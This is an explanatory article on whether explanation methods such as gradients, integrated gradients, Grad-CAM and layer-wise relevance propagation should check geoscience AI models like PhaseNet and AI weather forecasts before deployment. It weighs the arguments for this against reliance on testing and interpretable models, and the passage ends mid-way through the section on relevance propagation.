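# Explanation methods as a check on scientific AI models before deployment, in geoscience and other monitoring

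## How AI models are used and tested in scientific monitoring

Scientific monitoring is the continuous measurement of a natural system, such as a fault zone, a volcano, an unstable slope or the atmosphere, to detect changes that need study or action. Over the past decade, observatories and forecasting centres have begun doing parts of this work with machine-learning models, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules a scientist wrote. Such a model can be highly accurate even if nobody, including its makers, can say which features of the data its answers depend on. Some geoscientists therefore propose that, before relying on a model, users apply explanation methods, which are techniques for identifying the inputs or internal parts that influenced an output.

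### From ground motion to catalogue entry

A seismometer records ground motion in three directions (east–west, north–south and vertical), and seismologists call these recordings components. An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the rock. P waves compress and stretch the rock along their path and arrive first because they travel faster. S waves shear the rock sideways and arrive while the ground is still shaking with scattered P-wave energy, so their onset is harder to spot. The delay between the two grows with distance from the earthquake, and seismologists use arrival times from several stations to work out where and when the earthquake happened.

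Marking these arrival times is called phase picking. For a long time, analysts did it by eye, with some help from automatic rules. A common rule, STA/LTA (short-term average over long-term average), divides the signal's average size over a short window by its average size over a longer one and triggers when the ratio jumps. It is fast, but noise can trigger it, and it times S waves poorly.

*PhaseNet* (Zhu and Beroza, 2018) replaced the rule with a neural network. The network takes 30 seconds of ground motion on all three components, at 100 samples a second. Software first rescales each component to zero mean and unit spread, which removes the absolute strength of the shaking. The network then passes short filters along the record, condensing it over four stages and expanding it back to full length over another four. For every sample, it outputs the probabilities of a P arrival, an S arrival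 and noise, which add up to one. The program records a pick at the time of each P or S probability peak above a threshold, which was 0.5 in the original paper.

A pick at one station is not enough to identify an earthquake, so a second program, the associator, groups picks from different stations that could share one source. Another program locates that source using a model of how fast waves travel through the local rock. The event then gets a magnitude and an entry in the catalogue, the network's running list of earthquakes. The National Geophysical Facility's *Scientists look to Mexico earthquake to see how well pretrained machine-learning methods perform* describes a recent case in which a team led by the seismologist Marc Garcia used such a workflow on the aftershocks of Mexico's magnitude 8.2 Tehuantepec earthquake of 2017 and obtained a catalogue of 11,374 events.

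Such a catalogue depends partly on the software's settings. Fonzetti, Bailo and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Probability Thresholds and Model Training on Phase Picking Performance*, ran PhaseNet on the 2016–2017 earthquakes of central Italy with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. In their preliminary results, the best threshold varied with the layout of the stations and the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

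Other monitoring tasks are broadly similar. At volcanoes, models search satellite radar images for the fringe patterns that appear when the ground has risen or sunk between two passes. For landslides, they rate how likely slopes are to fail, or detect signals from moving rock in seismic records. In weather forecasting, a model takes the present state of the atmosphere on a global grid, computes the state a few hours later, and repeats this step on its own output until it reaches the end of the forecast.

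### Training data, test data and scores

PhaseNet learned from arrival times that analysts in Northern California had marked over more than thirty years. Zhu and Beroza divided roughly 780,000 labelled recordings into three parts. They used the training set (623,054 recordings) to adjust the network's filters until its probabilities came close to the analysts' marks, and the validation set (77,866) to compare versions of the network and choose settings. They held back the test set (78,592) until the end, so that a good score on it could not come from memorising. They stratified the split by station, which ordinarily puts recordings from each station in all three parts. In that case, the test used new recordings from mostly familiar sites, and models often lose accuracy at unfamiliar ones.

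For scoring, Zhu and Beroza counted a pick as correct if it fell within 0.1 seconds of the analyst's mark. Precision is the share of the model's picks that are correct. Recall is the share of real arrivals that the model found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high score by picking everything or by picking only the obvious cases. The table converts the published scores into counts per 1,000 real arrivals (correct plus missed) for PhaseNet and an older automatic method, the AR picker.

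| Method and wave | Correct picks | False picks | Missed arrivals | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseNet, P | 857 | 56 | 143 | 0.939 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| PhaseNet, S | 755 | 130 | 245 | 0.853 | 0.755 | 0.801 |
| AR picker, P | 558 | 442 | 442 | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.558 |
| AR picker, S | 144 | 594 | 856 | 0.195 | 0.144 | 0.165 |

A pick that comes 0.2 seconds late counts as false here, so part of the "false" column is loose timing of a real arrival.

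F1 does not count the stretches of noise in which the model correctly reported nothing. This matters because earthquakes usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of a live data stream. Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed (2025), in *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection*, used PhaseNet as a plain event detector for the tiny earthquakes that hydraulic fracturing sets off. A 30-second window counted as an event if the P or S probability anywhere in it passed a threshold. On 9,000 windows from a collection that was half events and half noise, the detector reached an F1 of 0.97 with a recall of 0.96. Those figures imply false alarms on roughly 2 per cent of the noise windows.

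Now suppose the same detector runs for a day at one station, which makes 2,880 windows, and ten of them contain an earthquake. It would find nearly all ten but also raise some 57 false alarms, so only about one detection in seven would be real. Precision falls from 0.98 to about 0.14 because earthquakes are rarer, even though the model and its error rate on noise are unchanged. Seismic networks therefore need further filters. A system that Zhou, Tam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward an AI-Enhanced Near-Real-Time Earthquake Cataloging System* keeps a candidate arrival only if one model finds it repeatedly in overlapping windows or several models find it.

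All these scores measure agreement with human analysts, who disagree among themselves. Zhu and Beroza note that analysts apply different criteria and that one analyst's picks may vary over time. They allowed for this by training PhaseNet on a narrow bell curve around each marked time (standard deviation 0.1 seconds) instead of a single instant. They thought analysts had made mistakes in some of the test cases that counted against the network.

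Analysts also label only a small part of what sensors record. *Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking* reports that a model called PickNet obtained 97,998 P-wave and 92,229 S-wave arrival times for 300 earthquakes in Japan, while the national catalogue held 13,765 and 8,643. If most of the extra arrival times are real, a test that treated the catalogue as complete would mark many correct answers as errors.

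Labels are scarcest for the events that matter most. Very large earthquakes are rare, so training data contain few of them, and Wald (2020) thought in *Improving Earthquake Monitoring with Deep Learning* that traditional detection might remain the better choice for them. For volcanoes, the categories themselves are also a problem. Thorossian (2026) points out in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* that the usual classes of volcanic signal overlap, that their definitions follow local convention, and that observatories often relabel events after the fact during an eruption crisis.

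### Why the models are hard to read

An analyst can see why STA/LTA triggered by looking at the two averages, but PhaseNet has no equivalent. Its behaviour depends on the numerical values of many filters, each working on the output of earlier ones, and training sets those values without assigning them meanings. Zhu and Beroza could only suggest that the learned features "might implicitly include polarization", the direction of ground motion that some older methods measure explicitly to tell P from S waves. They also trained a variant of the network and found that the values in its deepest layer formed separate groups for P waves, S waves and noise. The network had evidently learned some difference between the three, but the grouping does not show what that difference was.

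The output probability also does not show how far to trust a pick. Abdullin and colleagues cite earlier work in which PhaseNet's scores were sometimes high and sometimes low for both true and false picks, and a cut-off of 0.5 did not work well on their own data.

### Models in routine service

A model is deployed when an institution uses its output in regular work. Analysts build on its picks, forecasters consult its maps, and other programs take its numbers as input. Deployment is most advanced in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation on 25 February 2025. On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which computes many forecasts from slightly different starting points to show the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF reports that the current ensemble version, in service since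 12 May 2026, runs four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead in six-hour steps.

In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched its own suite of AI weather models on 17 December 2025. According to NOAA, the suite consists of a single-forecast model, an ensemble and a hybrid ensemble. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the single-forecast model needs up to 99.7 per cent less computing than its conventional counterpart. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that hurricane forecasters were increasingly using AI by October 2026. Both agencies run the new models alongside their physics-based ones. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson for the US National Weather Service said that the AI models supplement the physics-based models and are not meant to replace them.

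Earthquake monitoring uses AI models less consistently. The Southern California Seismic Network runs PhaseNet after its real-time system and before an analyst reviews the results. *Improvements from incorporating machine learning algorithms into near real-time operational post-processing* (Tepp, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports two to three times as many picks as with the previous method, with slightly better accuracy. The network also uses a second procedure to re-examine clusters of picks that the real-time system could not assemble into an earthquake. It correctly detects events in 65 to 70 per cent of the clusters that contain them, with a false event rate of about 5 per cent.

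Texas has used a different deep-learning picker since 2023, with delays of 10 to 45 minutes. *Implementation of AI/ML Detection of Seismicity as a Real-time SeisComP Module* (Muñoz Lopez, 2025) describes a version that delivers picks in under a minute. *A Deep-Learning-Based Real-Time Microearthquake Monitoring System (RT-MEMS) for Taiwan* reports that researchers there are running three real-time systems for very small earthquakes. Even so, Zhou and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the use of AI pickers in the routine operations of regional networks "has remained limited".

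The harm an error does depends on where in this chain it occurs. In Southern California's post-processing, an analyst has to correct a false pick, and a missed magnitude 1 earthquake leaves a small gap in a catalogue. At a volcano observatory, a false alarm can cause a needless evacuation and make the next warning less credible, while a missed precursor can leave people in the path of an eruption. Thorossian recommends accounting for the unequal harms of misses and false alarms in training, or adjusting the threshold afterwards. In the simplest case, let M be the harm from a miss, F the harm from a false alarm and p the probability that an event is real. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, that is, when p exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.1. The calculation is sound only if one in ten events with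 a score of 0.1 is real, and the erratic scores that Abdullin and colleagues describe do not meet that condition.

### Three questions under the name of validation

People who say that they have validated a model may mean that it scores well on data it has not seen, that it reaches its answers for physically sound reasons, or that it is fit for its intended use. A held-out test set measures the first of these, and a model can score well on it but still fail either of the others.

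Whether a model is fit for use depends on the task. The Texas picker, with its delay of up to 45 minutes, worked well for building a catalogue but would have been useless for warnings. In weather forecasting, ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* cautions that over-optimised models can earn excellent scores while their real forecasts get worse. ECMWF therefore also measures "activity", roughly how much a forecast varies, because an average error score can favour forecasts that smooth away extremes. Two early AI models put tropical cyclone Freddy in about the right place but got its central pressure wrong, so a forecaster could have used them for the storm's track but not its strength. A model can also become less fit for use when its input data change. When ECMWF prepared a new version of its physics-based system, which supplies the starting conditions for AIFS, the existing AI ensemble did worse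 on the new data, and the centre had to replace both systems on the same day.

It is harder to determine from outside why a model gives the answers it does. Thorossian warns that a classifier may rely on the spectral "fingerprint" of a particular station instead of the properties of the seismic source. If one station supplies most of the examples of one kind of event, its fingerprint predicts the label, and the model scores well on any test set from the same stations. The model can then fail when an operator changes the instrument or the volcano near that station starts to behave differently. Machine-learning researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, and advocates of explanation methods mainly hope to catch shortcuts before a model is deployed.

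## The case for checking explanations before deployment, and the case against

### The proposal in geoscience

Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues (2025) made the general case for explanation methods in *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience*, published in *Nature Geoscience*. They argue that as AI models become more complex, scientists may find it harder to understand the predictions in physical terms. People who face a natural hazard may then distrust a model and decline to use it. Explanation methods recover some of that understanding, and the article's thesis is that this can build trust in the results and encourage more geoscientists to adopt AI.

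The team also counted how often research papers mention these methods. According to ECMWF, AI appeared in 25.5 per cent of papers and explanation methods in 6.1 per cent. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), a German research institute where several of the team work, describes the sample as 2.3 million abstracts of geoscience-related articles from 2007 to 2022, all from the preprint server arXiv. That is hard to accept, because arXiv passed two million papers in all subjects only around the start of 2022. Also, 6.1 per cent of 2.3 million would be about 140,000 papers, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science*, found little more than 9,000 peer-reviewed articles on explanation methods in all fields by the end of 2023, and 285 in Earth system science. The percentages probably refer to a smaller set of papers or rest on very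 broad search terms. It may be more informative that papers mentioned AI about four times as often as they mentioned ways of explaining it.

To find out why, the team surveyed researchers who had contributed case studies to a United Nations-backed group on AI for natural disaster management. Researchers said they used explanation methods to build trust, learn from the data and make their systems more efficient. Those who did not use them cited the effort, time and resources required. According to ECMWF, people working on natural hazards and surveying prioritized explainability only when paying users or funding agencies demanded it. The respondents were model developers, so their answers are evidence of what developers want from explanations, but not that explanations find faults.

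Dramsch and colleagues make four recommendations. Funders, reviewers and institutions deploying AI should consider whether explanation methods apply to the work they are handling. Users need teaching material on how each method works and where it fails. Geoscientists and AI specialists should form partnerships, and developers should build explanation into standard workflows. Neither institute's summary of the recommendations includes a criterion that a model must meet before deployment.

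Abdullin and colleagues come closer to proposing a formal check. They expect explainability to become "a best practice to validate models before deployment" as more AI models enter geophysics. They make this prediction after discussing a type of neural network that could search continuous recordings for anomalies. Explanations might show whether such a network responds to real seismic signals or to artefacts. Their own experiments applied explanation methods to PhaseNet.

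### What advocates want explanations to do

Advocates usually give several reasons together for checking explanations before deployment, but each requires something different of an explanation. The most ambitious is catching shortcuts, which Fraunhofer HHI says explanation methods can do. This works only if the explanation matches what the model computes and the person reading it recognises the shortcut. The reader may miss the shortcut even if the explanation is perfect. For example, a station's spectral fingerprint is present throughout a recording, so a heatmap along the time axis could look quite normal even if the model depends on that fingerprint.

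Another reason is to check the model against physics. Seismologists expect P waves to show most clearly on the vertical component and S waves on the horizontal ones. Abdullin and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in PhaseNet's attributions and took it as grounds for confidence. The check assumes that a sound model's explanation will look right to an expert. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation in which this assumption fails.

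One study simulated hospital patients and trained a model on 20,000 of them to diagnose kidney disease from age, smoking, high blood pressure and insulin prescriptions. In the simulation, age raised the risk of kidney disease. But age and kidney disease also each raised the chance of being in hospital, and the training data included only hospital patients. Among those patients, the younger ones were more likely to have kidney disease because they had fewer other reasons for admission. The explanation method therefore showed higher age lowering the predicted risk. It also ranked insulin as the strongest predictor, although insulin had no effect on the disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the insulin prescriptions and the kidney disease, but it was not one of the model's inputs.

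The model performed well on 100,000 further simulated patients. It ranked a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it 80 per cent of the time, and its predicted risks matched the actual frequencies. An expert who rejected it because age seemed to affect risk in the wrong direction would have discarded a useful model for that hospital. Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanation methods describe patterns a model has learned from its data, and that these patterns need not match causes.

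The same thing could happen with an earthquake catalogue. A network detects small earthquakes only when they are close, so the distant ones in its catalogue are mostly large. Suppose a model estimates magnitude from recordings that software has rescaled, removing the absolute strength of the shaking. It could learn to treat a long delay between P and S waves as a sign of a large earthquake. A seismologist would object that the delay depends on distance, not directly on size. The estimates could still be good until the operator installed more sensitive instruments and small, distant earthquakes entered the catalogue. The odd explanation would be a good reason to retest the model after the upgrade, rather than to reject it beforehand.

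Diagnosing errors is a more modest aim, because someone already knows that the model has gone wrong. Abdullin and colleagues cite earlier work that used an explanation to trace a false detection to a brief spike of noise. A developer can test this by removing the spike and running the model again, so a misleading explanation wastes some time but does little other harm. Huang and colleagues report that most AI modellers in Earth system science use explanations in this way, to decide which data to add or how to change the model.

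The remaining reason is to persuade users. Abdullin and colleagues say that seismologists hesitate to act on detections they do not fully understand, and Dramsch and colleagues' article is mainly about trust. But an explanation can persuade people without being correct. A convincing heatmap could increase the use of a bad model as easily as a good one, so greater trust is useful only if other evidence has established that the model deserves it. Dramsch seems to accept part of this. In comments to ECMWF, he described explainability as "one aspect of the diagnostic toolkit", to be used alongside the centre's existing methods of evaluating forecasts, and wanted a trusted body to make the final decisions.

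### The case for relying on tests

Much of the opposition comes from medicine. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on software that supports clinical decisions, summarises the view that a system's performance matters more than its ability to explain its outputs, provided the outputs are accurate enough and well validated. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting a plausible theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that less drastic operations gave the same chance of survival.

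Critics who reason this way fear that requiring explanations will lead institutions to choose a less accurate model, or to accept a poor one because its explanations sound good. They want institutions to define the exact task, compare the model with current practice under real conditions, approve it only for uses in which it has passed, and keep auditing it in service. The argument applies fairly well to volcano monitoring. Volcanologists have no complete theory of what precedes an eruption, so their expectations are an uncertain standard for judging a model's explanations.

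Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a related argument about health care in 2021. They warned that explanations computed after training offer "false hope", because such explanations give an appearance of understanding without a reliable foundation (reported in Oh, 2024, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*). They were particularly concerned about confirmation bias. A heatmap marks a region of the input, but the viewer has to supply the reason it matters. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on a lung scan may assume that the model found the abnormality the doctor would have looked for there. A seismologist could make the same assumption about a highlighted P wave.

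Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a philosophical basis for relying on tests. They wrote about computer simulations, which perform too many steps for any person to follow, but they thought much of their account could extend to other uses of computers. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of a large simulation. They propose computational reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time.

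In their account, evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

- verification and validation, in which developers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements
- robustness analysis, in which researchers see whether differently built models agree
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge on its own a rather weak source of evidence, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and they rate verification and validation more highly. An explanation check before deployment would rely heavily on expert judgment, since an expert looks at a heatmap and decides whether it makes sense. They also require each source of evidence to be reliable. By that standard, an explanation method needs a record of correct results before anyone can use it to approve a model.

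Reliabilism is easiest to apply where a record builds up quickly. A weather centre can check its forecasts every day, but a volcano observatory may wait decades between eruptions. Suppose a warning model has handled all ten eruptions so far correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls below 5 per cent only when p exceeds about 0.26. Ten successes therefore cannot rule out a model that fails one time in four. After 1,000 successes in a row, the limit drops to about 0.3 per cent. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and that conditions stay the same, so a change of instrument could make much of the record irrelevant. Advocates of explanation methods can fairly reply that they most want help with rare, dangerous events, which are also the hardest to test for.

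### Readable models instead of explained ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build models that people can read from the start, rather than choose between explaining an opaque model and simply testing it. Such a model might be a short list of rules, or its design might force it to satisfy known physical constraints, as in a landslide model whose predicted risk can only rise as rainfall increases.

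Rudin's main objection is that any explanation simpler than the original model must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. An approximation could predict the program's scores fairly well from race even if the program never received that information.

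This objection is strongest against explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. Abdullin and colleagues instead measured the network directly, by blanking out PhaseNet's three input components in every combination and recording how its output changed. Even direct measurements can leave out most of what matters, which is another of Rudin's complaints about explanations. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with two nearly identical heatmaps, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The heatmaps show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. Rudin adds that researchers often publish only the heatmap for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

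Many people accept opaque models because they believe readable ones are less accurate. Huang and colleagues say readable models typically perform worse, while Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tabular data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team made larger improvements by using readable results to find and correct mistakes in the data. For predicting rearrest, a three-rule model using only age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information.

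Monitoring models use both tables and raw signals. Landslide models often work from quantities such as slope angle, rock type and rainfall, so Rudin's evidence applies to them fairly directly. PhaseNet receives thousands of successive measurements of ground motion, none of which means much alone. In Zhu and Beroza's test, it did far better on S waves than the older AR picker. The AR picker is hardly the best readable method anyone could build now, so the comparison does not refute Rudin. But a seismic network that wanted a better readable picker today would need someone to build it first.

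Rudin also mentions machine-learning pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. These are reasonable warnings about opaque models in monitoring, but they also support the case for testing, because comparing a model's output with official air sensor readings can expose that kind of error without any explanation of the model.

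### The defence of explanations after training

Oh accepts much of this criticism, including evidence that popular general-purpose methods can be unreliable, but still thinks post-hoc explanations can produce scientific knowledge. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models they know are partly false. On this view, an explanation can be useful if its users state where it holds and test what it suggests. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within acknowledged limits.

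Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations indicated that the best-performing model relied more on other cell types and on nerve structures than on the insulin-producing beta cells, which researchers had expected to matter most. The explanations also drew attention to fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances between the fat cells and the clusters directly. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the fat cells were significantly closer in people with diabetes. The explanations were imperfect but helped the researchers decide what to measure, and the evidence came from those separate measurements.

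This is a good argument for using explanations in research, but deployment is different. In research, a later experiment can reject a false hypothesis suggested by an explanation with modest effort. But an observatory wrongly reassured by an explanation may have no chance to run such an experiment before the model has to give a warning. Oh's argument supports a check before deployment only when users treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test. For example, if a heatmap suggests that a volcanic classifier depends on one station, its developers should retrain it without that station's data and then test it on that data.

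Oh also responds to Rudin, arguing that it is inconsistent to accept a readable model's simplification of the world but reject an explanation's simplification of a model. In practice, though, a readable model makes the predictions itself, so its errors lower its test score. An explanation can be wrong without affecting any score, because the opaque model still makes the predictions, so someone has to test the explanation separately.

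Oh argues more convincingly that human experts often cannot say how they reached a judgement, and that the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations. Researchers can at least probe an AI system repeatedly under controlled conditions. However, Oh acknowledges relying mainly on one case study and not specifying how closely an explanation must match a model before scientists should use it.

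### What any check can establish

Tests and explanations share a limit that earth scientists were debating long before these models existed. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that scientists can confirm a model of an open natural system but can never verify it, in the strict sense of proving it true. A natural system is open because unmeasured influences can always act on it, so a model may agree with observations for the wrong reasons. For example, when scientists locate an earthquake, an error in the assumed speed of waves through the rock can offset an error in the depth, and the calculated arrival times will still fit the recordings.

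If PhaseNet's heatmap highlights the start of a P wave, the network may have learned what P waves look like, or it may respond to any sudden movement, including a quarry blast or a passing lorry. A high score on a test set that contains few blasts or lorries also fits both possibilities. Testing the network on a recording of a quarry blast would help to distinguish them. Such tests can justify more confidence in a model by ruling out alternatives, but they cannot rule out all of them. However, one clear failure at an unfamiliar station would disprove a claim that the model works at every station.

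### Where experiments could settle the argument

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much accuracy an institution should give up for an interpretable model. The rest depends on three claims that researchers can test. The first, which advocates rely on, is that explanations are faithful to the model. Rudin is right that a simplified explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, but a given method may still be right often enough to be useful. Researchers can test this by building models or datasets in which they know what drives the output, then comparing the explanations with the known answer.

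The claim that explanations reveal unsuspected faults is harder to support. A developer who already suspects that a model has learned a station's fingerprint could test for it without a heatmap. In a fair experiment, researchers would plant a fault in some models, leave others sound and give the explanations to people who do not know which models are faulty. They would have to count false alarms as well as discoveries, because Carriero and colleagues' simulation shows that a model can perform well and still have an explanation that looks wrong.

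Finally, advocates must show that explanations add something to test scores. A 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, treats predictive accuracy, plausibility, faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties, and warns against treating evidence for one as evidence for the others. Advocates should compare a team that has thorough test results with a team that has the same results plus explanations. If testing at unfamiliar stations finds the same shortcuts that explanations do, an observatory may not need the explanations. They would be more valuable for conditions that no available test covers, such as an earthquake larger than any in the records or an instrument not yet installed.

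## How the main explanation methods work

All the methods in this section treat the trained model as a fixed function F and score parts of its input x. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, look for readable patterns among a network's internal values. For PhaseNet, x consists of 3,001 samples of ground motion on each of three components, or 9,003 numbers in total. F(x) is the single number the analyst wants to explain, such as the highest P-wave probability in the window.

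### Sensitivity and attribution

Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Attribution is how much an input contributed to the output, compared with a reference input called the baseline. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) illustrates the difference with the function F = sin(x₁) + cos(x₂). When both inputs are zero, the output is 0 + 1 = 1. It changes with x₁ at a rate of cos(0) = 1 and with x₂ at a rate of −sin(0) = 0. The output is therefore sensitive only to x₁, although its whole value comes from the x₂ term. The two measures also have different units, so if x is ground velocity and F is a probability, sensitivity is a probability per unit of velocity and attribution is a probability.

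The example also shows why attribution needs a baseline. Giving x₂ all the credit assumes a comparison with a case where the cosine term is zero, such as x₂ = π/2. If the baseline is zero for both inputs, it is identical to the actual input, so there is no difference to explain and both inputs get an attribution of zero.

### The gradient and input times gradient

The gradient is the standard measure of sensitivity:

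gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the input, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ alone changes. Neural-network software can compute all 9,003 gradients in one backward pass, and the user does not have to choose a baseline.

Gradients can mislead when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1. The gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, even though this one input produced the entire output. PhaseNet's probabilities also level off near 1. When a network with two possible answers converts a raw score into a probability p, the slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The gradients for a pick with a probability near 1 can therefore be tiny throughout the recording. Analysts can avoid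 this part of the problem by explaining the raw score instead of the probability.

Input times gradient turns sensitivity into a rough attribution:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

If a model only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, each product is that input's exact contribution relative to an input of all zeros. This baseline is built in, and users may not realise they have accepted it. Any input equal to zero gets zero attribution. Ground motion crosses zero many times during a P wave, so the heatmap can have gaps in the middle of the wave that triggered the detection.

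The result also depends on where the measurement scale starts. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 0 °C, temperature contributes nothing. If the same model is rewritten for kelvins, temperature contributes 27.3 and a constant of −27.3 cancels it. When Mamalakis and colleagues lowered every input to a neural network by 1 and adjusted the network to keep its predictions the same, the heatmaps from input times gradient changed substantially.

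### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with levelling off by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A computer approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points along the line. With a baseline of zero, the average gradient for Sarpong and Commey's curve is 0.993, so the input gets full credit.

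The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(b), because the small changes along the line add up to the total change. Researchers call this property completeness. It fixes the total, but how the total is divided among the inputs can depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with F = x₁ × x₂ when both inputs are 1. Each input gets half the total if the baseline is zero for both, but x₂ gets all of it if the baseline is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Both answers are correct, because each compares the inputs with a different baseline.

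Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's score is near zero. For an earthquake detector, the obvious candidate is a flat line of zeros. The points along the path are then copies of the recording at gradually increasing amplitude. This is awkward for PhaseNet, whose inputs are rescaled beforehand. The network would never normally receive a recording at a tenth of its usual amplitude, yet its responses to such recordings help determine the attributions.

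Noise from the same station is a more realistic baseline, although a half-and-half mixture of noise and earthquake is still artificial. With this baseline, the attributions show what distinguishes the recording from that particular stretch of noise. Averaging the attributions over many stretches makes them depend less on which stretch is chosen.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed a method for finding the region of an image that supports a given answer. Abdullin and colleagues adapted it to seismograms. It works on feature maps, which record how strongly each of a layer's learned filters responds at each position. Let Aₖ(t) be the response of filter k at time position t, T the number of positions, and y the score under study. The calculation has four steps:

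1. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every value Aₖ(t) in the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Average the gradients for each filter to get its weight: wₖ = (1/T) × Σₜ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t).
3. Add up the weighted maps and replace negative totals with zero: L(t) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(t)).
4. Stretch L to the length of the input by interpolating between its values.

In an invented example, two filters each respond at four positions. The first filter has a weight of 0.5 and responses of 0, 2, 1 and 0. The second has a weight of −0.2 and responses of 1, 0, 3 and 1. The weighted totals are −0.2, 1.0, −0.1 and −0.2, so only the second position remains on the heatmap. The first filter also contributed positively at the third position, but the second filter's negative contribution was larger.

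Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values so that the heatmap would show only evidence for the chosen answer. This is reasonable when an analyst wants to know why a detector triggered. But if the detector missed an earthquake, the analyst may need to see what lowered the score, and the heatmap leaves that out.

Grad-CAM needs no baseline, but the user must choose a layer. PhaseNet's narrowest layer condenses the 30-second window to about twelve positions, each covering roughly 2.5 seconds, and the P and S waves of a nearby earthquake can arrive closer together than that. Layers nearer the output have finer time resolution. In any layer, Grad-CAM produces a single curve for all three components of the recording, because PhaseNet's first filters mix them. The curve shows where supporting evidence lies, but its values do not add up to the score.

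### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats the process until it reaches the input. Each unit j in a network receives a value xᵢ from each unit i below it, multiplies it by a weight wᵢⱼ, and adds the products to a constant cⱼ. Its total is zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + cⱼ. If Rⱼ is the share of the score already assigned to unit j, the z rule passes it down in proportion to what each lower unit supplied:

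Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose a unit has a share of 2 to divide between two lower units, which supplied +3 and −1, with no constant. The unit's total is 2, so dividing the share in proportion to the inputs gives the lower units 3 and −1. If the second input were −2.9, the total would be 0.1 and the lower units would get 60 and −58. These still add up to 2, but each is far larger in size than the original share because the inputs nearly cancel.

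A common alternative keeps only the positive terms:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

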